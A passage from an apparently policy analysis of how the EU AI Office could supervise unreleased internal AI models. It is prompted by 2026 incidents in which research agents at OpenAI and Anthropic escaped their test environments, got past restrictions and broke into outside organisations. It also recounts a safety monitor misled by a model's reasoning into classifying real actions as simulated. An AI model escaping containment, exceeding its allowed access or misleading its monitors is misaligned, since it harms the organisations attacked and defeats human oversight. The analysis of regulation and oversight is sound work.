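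A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase". The official said the Act becomes enforceable, however, if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide. The Commission reportedly compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

It is hard to find a legal basis for this in the Act. OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face by breaking into it, so the break-in did not place a model on the market. Nor does an accident look much like testing in real-world conditions, which the exclusion leaves out. (The British test of Mythos 5, with its deliberate internet connection, comes closer, but a foreign public body ran it.)

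The comparison with a virus also supports supervising the testing phase, though the official drew a different conclusion from it. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses have to follow containment rules at all times, not just after a leak. A regulator that stays out of the testing phase finds out that containment was inadequate only after it has failed.

According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's unnamed sources offered a better argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the breach is the company's earlier neglect, and the escape is only evidence of it. The argument relies on the Commission's view of the model lifecycle rather than on a theory about when an agent enters the market.

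The companies' accounts support this view to some extent. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June and let the tests continue. Anthropic says it could have found its mistake sooner by checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran, and that its audits before release did not reveal misbehaviour this serious. A defence lawyer could reply that the tests were the risk assessment that Article 55 requires, and that the Act does not require every test to go well. That is a fair point about a single accident, but it is less convincing for Anthropic's faulty set-up, which went unnoticed from January to July. It also does not address the separate duty to reduce the risks that an assessment finds.

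The argument about risk assessment applies to models that are on sale or intended for sale, so it may not cover IM1, which did the most damage. The Commission might still have a case over Sol, based on the duty to keep a model secure. If the research cluster that the agents took over gave any access to Sol's weights or infrastructure, OpenAI may have failed to protect Sol, and it would not matter that IM1 was the intruder. OpenAI says the cluster supported its virtual machines, so this argument may fail.

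A further difficulty is that OpenAI's incident and all four of Anthropic's happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation on how it runs such cases, gives the Commission five years from a breach to impose a fine. That does not settle whether the Commission can fine companies for conduct from before it had that power, and the companies would surely argue that it cannot. A failure that continued into August, such as poor monitoring of test environments, would be a safer basis for a case.

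### What the AI Office can do about an unreleased model

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office still prefers informal talks with providers and uses its formal powers when talks are not enough. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes those powers as a sequence. If the documents a company hands over are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand changes if it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk. A company can also offer commitments, and the Commission may end the matter by making them binding, much as it does in competition cases.

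When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand access to the source code, the weights and the hosting infrastructure, and can ask to change the model's internal state during testing. It can ask for at least as much access as the company's own employees have, and can require the company to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are doing. In an emergency, it can impose interim measures before opening proceedings if a first look suggests a breach and there is a risk of serious harm.

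For a model that the company has kept to itself, much of this depends on the legal dispute.

| Power | Model released in the EU | Model kept in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Yes | Yes, as far as the office needs it to check the company's released models. Beyond that, disputed. |
| Evaluate the model | Yes | Only if the Act covers the model |
| Require safeguards | Yes | Only if the Act covers the model |
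| Restrict, withdraw or recall it | Yes | No use, since no customer has it |
| Fine the company | Yes | Only if the company has breached a duty under the Act |
| Receive tips from staff | Yes | Yes |

Requests for information are the most useful of these powers for supervising internal models. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing one. OpenAI could decline to answer questions about IM1 by arguing that it is not legally the model's provider, but it would risk a fine and a long court case over a model it no longer uses. A company with European customers will usually answer, but a developer that sells nothing in the EU has much less reason to, and the AI Office would have little to threaten it with.

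The emergency powers also seem to be designed for products. The implementing regulation's example of an interim measure is stopping a company from offering a model on the market.

### Finding out what to ask about

The public learned of IM1 because its agents broke into a company that noticed. In Anthropic's incidents, none of the organisations it managed to contact in July had detected the intrusion. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's public disclosure, and without it the incidents might have stayed unknown even to Anthropic. Failure to detect incidents also weakens the Code's rules on reporting serious ones, since the deadline starts only when a company learns that its model was involved.

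Even a thorough search can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search overlooked the one in January. The company then ran an automated filter over about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it selected. The AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July, so each would have had to read more than 12 million transcripts to cover the full set. A regulator therefore has to rely on software, probably the company's own, and that software can also be wrong. One of the monitors that Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

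Independent researchers appear to have had a closer look so far than the AI Office, but only because the companies gave them access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models and published their report on 26 August, two days after the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Anthropic agreed to let METR examine its incidents for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period in question and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. METR can continue after that only if both sides agree, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. No law requires Anthropic to do so, and a company with more to hide could refuse such an arrangement altogether.

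Trade secrets are less of an obstacle for the AI Office than for everyone else. The Commission can demand confidential material but generally may not publish it. When it shows a company the evidence in a case, it gives documents containing other companies' secrets only to a few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whose names it knows in advance. Anthropic published one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the organisations its models had attacked. If the Commission fines or clears either company, outsiders may find it hard to judge whether the decision was right.

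Supervision is harder still because most of the staff and servers concerned are in the United States. Christoph's list of powers does not include a right to search a company's offices. The Commission can interview employees, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), but it would be hard to compel an engineer in San Francisco to talk. American authorities are in a better position. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on the day of Virkkunen's speech in Dublin.

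Internal use can also end before an investigation starts. OpenAI began training its new research models in May, and the break-in happened in July. The company had quarantined IM1's weights by the time it published its report on 26 August, two days after the AI Office sent its first requests. An evaluation of IM1 could still show what the model could do, but it would come too late to change how OpenAI used it. If a developer uses a model for three months to help build its successor and then retires it, a regulator that relies on written requests may never act in time to affect that use.

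### Insiders, experts and staff

A tip from inside the company could save months. When its powers began, the AI Office opened a whistleblower tool that lets people who work with providers securely report possible violations. It might have helped in OpenAI's case, because some employees knew in late May that agents were getting online. But the tool is for breaches of the Act, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers unreleased research models, so an employee would have to guess whether it applies. It is also doubtful that European rules against retaliation would protect an employee in California.

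The Scientific Panel can also vote, by simple majority, to send the AI Office a formal alert, which allows the office to demand information, evaluate a model or require measures. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert must give reasons and the relevant facts. The experts can hardly do that for a model they don't know exists. At their October meeting, according to Euronews, they worried that many incidents go unreported.

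The AI Office is also small. In July it had 145 employees, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. In June Virkkunen had put the safety unit at over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, Pisonero Hernández reported. McNeil writes that the office is adding 38 people, but Soares reports that the Commission has proposed 38 posts and needs the EU's 2027 budget to pay for them. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

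The office has so few staff that its choice of cases matters. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that it should concentrate on the handful of companies with the most capable models rather than wait for a major incident. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should cover fundamental rights as well as hacking and loss of control (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). Touzet's advice suits internal use better, because only a few companies have unreleased models of this kind and checking them takes rare skills.

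The first case would also be a political test. Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission fined Google €890 million in July. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi he feared Washington would treat enforcement of the AI Act the same way. A case about a product that Europeans use would be easier to defend than one about a research model in California, even if the research model did more harm.

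## Ways to close the gaps and the objections to them

The European Commission could clarify some of the disputed points without waiting for a case against OpenAI or Anthropic. Other fixes require action by a court, the EU's legislators or all the member states. The table lists the options from least to most demanding, with rough time estimates based on how long similar steps have taken.

| Repair | Who adopts it | Likely time | Gap it could narrow |
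|---|---|---|---|
| Revised guidelines | The Commission alone | Months | Internal use, and models that customers bring to Europe |
| Revised Code of Practice | The AI Office and each signatory | About a year | Internal use by signatories |
| Court ruling | The Court of Justice, once somebody brings a case | Two to seven years | Whichever gap the case concerns |
| Amendment of the Act | Parliament and member states, on a Commission proposal | One to three years after the proposal | Internal use, models sold only abroad, exports |
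| Separate rules on military AI | The member states, perhaps unanimously | Unknown | Military and national security use |

### Guidelines and the Code

The European Commission (2025) promised to review its guidelines for general-purpose models when practical experience, such as enforcement cases and Court rulings, makes this necessary. It may amend or withdraw them. The incidents of summer 2026 seem to be reason enough for a review. The first edition took about three months from public consultation to publication.

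The most useful change would be to restore a condition from the Commission's older questions and answers, under which the exception for purely internal processes never covers a model with systemic risk. The Commission could also clarify in the guidelines whether "own use in the Union" depends on the location of the staff or the servers, and when a test becomes ordinary use. Pistillo offers a possible answer to the last question. He reads the exclusions as complementary, so that work before internal deployment is outside the Act, internal use is inside it, and AI built and used only for science is exempt throughout.

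Guidelines can only explain the Act, so they cannot make research in San Francisco count as placing a model on the EU market. If the Commission fined a company based on a guideline that read the Act broadly, the EU courts could ignore the guideline. The Commission might also withdraw a guideline under pressure from the US government, since it can do so without a vote.

The Code of Practice has the same limit, and it also depends on companies' consent. Its first regular review is due by mid-2027. A new version could require a full risk assessment when a company gives its whole staff access to a model, and could require the Model Report at that point instead of at launch. But the European Commission only invites signatories to sign an updated text. The experts who led the drafting wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately in exceptional cases, according to their statement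 on the Future of Life Institute's website. Such an update probably couldn't bind a company that hasn't agreed to it.

Under the original Article 56(6), the Commission could get around a company's refusal to sign a code by giving the code general validity in the EU. It could do so through an implementing act, a type of binding decision that needs no new legislation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that paragraph with one that lets the Commission assess and monitor codes but no longer mentions general validity. The Commission therefore seems to have lost its simplest way to extend the Code to Meta. Even a generally valid Code would only have spelled out the duties of providers, so it would not have helped with a model that legally has no provider.

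### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission presented the Omnibus as a way to simplify the Act, with later dates for high-risk systems, lighter paperwork for mid-sized companies and more central oversight. When the European Parliament approved the package in June 2026, it stressed that the Act's main provisions would stay. Parliament and the member states added a ban on apps that create fake nude images.

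The Omnibus amended Article 2 but didn't change the parts that create the gaps. The changes concern products that have their own safety laws, the Act's relationship with data protection law, and a new power for the Commission to limit requirements that other product laws already cover. It also requires the Commission to write further guidelines on high-risk systems, but none on internal use.

The new enforcement powers matter more. For most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, AI Office officials may now enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to keep data. The AI Office's powers over models, as Christoph describes them, include no such inspections. Officials could in principle visit the Dublin office to check the assistant that its staff use, because even the narrow reading of the Act treats that assistant as an AI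 system in service in the EU. An order to keep data could preserve the logs of a system that the company was about to retire.

This power is useful, but it would probably not avoid the dispute about models. An inspection has to concern the duties for systems, and few of those apply to a coding assistant. The servers and most of the engineers would also still be in California.

Companies had mostly lobbied for delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act's main duties. During the original negotiations over the Act, civil society groups had opposed the military exclusion and asked for an export ban. The final text of the Omnibus adopts neither of these demands and does not mention internal deployment.

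### A ruling from the Court of Justice

A company fined by the Commission can challenge the fine in the EU courts. Euronews called the enquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic the first enforcement test of the AI rules, and they could also lead to the first judgment on "placing on the market". But the judges may never reach that question if the Commission builds its case on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, because they would not need to decide whether OpenAI's internal research model had a provider.

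It would also be slow. The Commission fined Google in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the Court of Justice gave the final judgment in 2024. The Court usually answers questions from national courts faster, in about a year and a half on average. An employee in Dublin might sue after an internal model ranked her too low for promotion, and the Irish judge might ask the Court whether her employer had placed that model on the market. She would have to show that the answer mattered to her claim.

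A ruling could also confirm the gap. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act, but that warning holds only while the law is uncertain. If the Court adopted the narrow reading, cautious companies that now assess their internal models could stop, and only legislation could make them resume. Those who favour broad coverage should perhaps not rush to bring a test case with weak facts.

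### Amending the Act

Under the Act's review clause, *Article 112*, the European Commission must evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. By August 2029 it must report on the Act as a whole and, where appropriate, propose amendments. By August 2031 it must also assess enforcement. The clause does not list the Act's scope as a specific topic for review, though a report on the whole Act could hardly avoid it.

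The Commission also reviews parts of the Act each year, but only the banned practices and the list of high-risk uses. A summary on the Portuguese government's digital portal, *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, reports that the Commission found there was too little experience to judge whether to add new bans, and that nobody had yet reported a breach of the existing ones.

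The Commission doesn't have to wait for these dates. Article 112(10) requires it to propose amendments "if necessary", in particular because of developments in technology, and sets no deadline. The Omnibus went from proposal to law in about eight months, whereas the original Act took more than three years. Changing the Act's scope would be more controversial than delaying its rules, as the Omnibus did, so it would probably take longer. Waiting for the general review looks too slow to address internal use, because OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, more than a year before the review's report is due.

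An amendment's effect depends on its wording. The smallest change would extend "putting into service" to general-purpose models. That would settle the argument about recital 97 and cover Heron when the Dublin staff use it, but the company could avoid the duties by allowing access only in San Francisco.

Legislators could instead place the duty on the company. Any developer that sells a model with systemic risk in the EU would have to assess its more capable internal models too, wherever it uses them, and report the results to the AI Office. The same rule could cover models sold only in America. It would not cover a developer with no business in Europe, but the EU would find such a developer nearly impossible to supervise anyway.

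Another possibility is to add AI research to the high-risk list. High-risk rules cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, so the dispute about models would matter less. The Commission must already consider by August 2028 whether the list needs new areas. However, the high-risk rules are mostly about good data, documentation and human oversight. They would fit a research agent badly, because the main worry is whether it can escape its test environment or help build something people cannot control.

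To cover exports, legislators could return to Parliament's 2023 proposal to apply the Act to European companies that sell banned systems abroad. The member states would have to accept a provision they left out of the final deal in December 2023.

### Separate rules for military AI

Removing the military exclusion from the AI Act would be the most direct fix, but it is also the least likely, because the governments that insisted on the exclusion would have to vote to remove it. It would also bring weapons under rules written for products such as recruitment software. A separate legal instrument makes more sense. In January 2021 the European Parliament called for an EU legal framework on AI that included military uses, but the Commission's proposal that April left them out.

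One legal basis for EU rules on military AI would be the common foreign and security policy. Decisions there normally require unanimity and cannot be ordinary legislation, and the Court of Justice has almost no jurisdiction over them. The result might be shared principles much like NATO's. Internal market law would allow firmer rules, at least for suppliers. Like the existing directives on defence goods, such rules could bind arms companies, for instance by requiring them to document, test and secure their AI, though governments could still invoke their essential security interests to depart from the rules.

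Conditions on EU funding would be easier to adopt. EU law already bars the European Defence Fund from financing lethal autonomous weapons that could strike people without meaningful human control. The EU could add requirements on testing and documentation, and oblige companies to report what happens to a system after the project ends. Besliu found that no EU institution now tracks this. These conditions would cover only projects the fund pays for, and none of the surveillance that worries ECNL and EDRi.

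A law on surveillance might work better if it placed duties on the companies that supply intelligence services, as EU telecoms privacy law does. Governments would object that this lets the EU supervise their secret services through their contractors. That objection has some merit, but a similar one failed in the Court's 2020 ruling on phone companies.

### California's Senate Bill 53

California has already tried the direct solution of naming internal use in the law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, was among those that opposed even the milder bill unless legislators amended it, according to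 an analysis for the California State Assembly.

Under California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a large enough model, whether or not it ever sells the model. This avoids the EU's problem of deciding whether an unreleased model has a provider.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
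| Size of company | Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | No minimum |
| Reports on internal use | A summary of any risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | In the Model Report, at launch |
| Serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Two to 15 days under the Code |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

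Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also explain how they review risks when deciding to release a model or to "use it extensively internally", and how they protect unreleased weights. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework. The framework must therefore cover decisions to roll out a model widely to staff, whereas the Code lets signatories choose their own trigger points.

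SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It lets companies decide which risks are acceptable. It would not apply to Heron, because Heron's 3 × 10^25 operations are above the EU's threshold but below California's. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions.

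OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under SB 53 either. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The closest reporting category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents got past their restrictions, but it is much less clear whether they deceived the company in the sense of the law.

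The public cannot check what companies have filed about internal use. Companies send their risk summaries confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 exempts the summaries from the state's public records law. From 2027 the state must publish anonymised annual reports, but these cover safety incidents and whistleblowers' reports, not the summaries. Outsiders can read the companies' frameworks, such as the one Anthropic published in December 2025, and the reports that accompany new releases. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts those public reports with the AI Act, under which similar information goes directly to regulators.

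### New York and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, applies to large developers of the most advanced models, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted while both were still bills. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to SB 53, so it should cover internal use in much the same way. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.

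The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor with access to a company's research systems could learn more about internal use than the AI Office can now, and the accord includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code. But it is too early to say whether the auditors will look at internal use or who will see their findings, and a company that breaks its commitments may face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

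### Whether American rules could fill the European gaps

California's SB 53 could partly close the gap on internal use. The companies that worry safety researchers most have their engineers in California, so Californian officials are better placed to question them than European ones. If the law makes a developer test its research model properly, Europeans benefit too.

The AI Office would not automatically receive any of this information. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies but does not mention foreign regulators. Its whistleblower rules protect certain staff who go to the attorney general or a federal authority, but not those who go to the AI Office. The AI Office could ask a company directly for its Californian risk summary, which would take almost no effort to provide, but the company might refuse if it considers the model outside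 the AI Act.

American rules are also less secure than they look from Europe, because Congress could pass a law that pre-empts SB 53 without consulting anyone in the EU. They do not address military AI either. SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

### Research, trade and withheld models

Researchers have good reason to fear a broader AI Act, since many already struggle to tell whether its exemptions cover them. But the EU could limit any rules on internal use by copying California's revenue threshold, which excludes practically every university. The rules would then apply to a few companies that already write similar documents for California. A rival with lower revenue and an equally capable model would be exempt, which is a drawback, but a smaller one than covering every doctoral student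 with a large computing grant.

A more serious objection to the company-wide duty is that it would reach into other countries. A firm in San Francisco would have to report to Brussels about work done entirely in America. The duty would interfere less than a ban if it required only assessment and disclosure and let the company decide whether to use the model. But it would also give a second government copies of very sensitive secrets, and thieves a second place to steal them from.

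A fair objection is that the EU may not be able to enforce any of this. In spring 2026, *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, in The Decoder, pointed out that European officials depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. LaCasse reports that Anthropic turned down a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Fines have been possible since August, which should help with companies that sell in Europe. A duty that the AI Office cannot check may still change behaviour, because a false report is riskier for a company than silence. It would work much better, though, with more technical staff in Brussels.

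The risk of trade friction is a reason for a rule that treats all developers alike. A duty tied to capability and revenue would also apply to France's Mistral if it met the thresholds, and EU officials could cite California's law as evidence that the idea is not anti-American. That may not persuade a US administration that described a competition fine on Google as robbery. The threat of tariffs could well stop the Commission from proposing an amendment, and member states that export a lot to America would have reason to welcome that.

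Developers might also respond by keeping models out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its Llama models in 2024. Europeans would then lose useful tools, including ones for defending their networks. But under the present rules, a developer avoids the duties for a model by withholding it. If the duties covered all the models of any company that sells in Europe, the developer would gain nothing by withholding Heron while selling its other models there. It could avoid the duties only by giving up its European customers, which would cost the largest developers far more than the reports.
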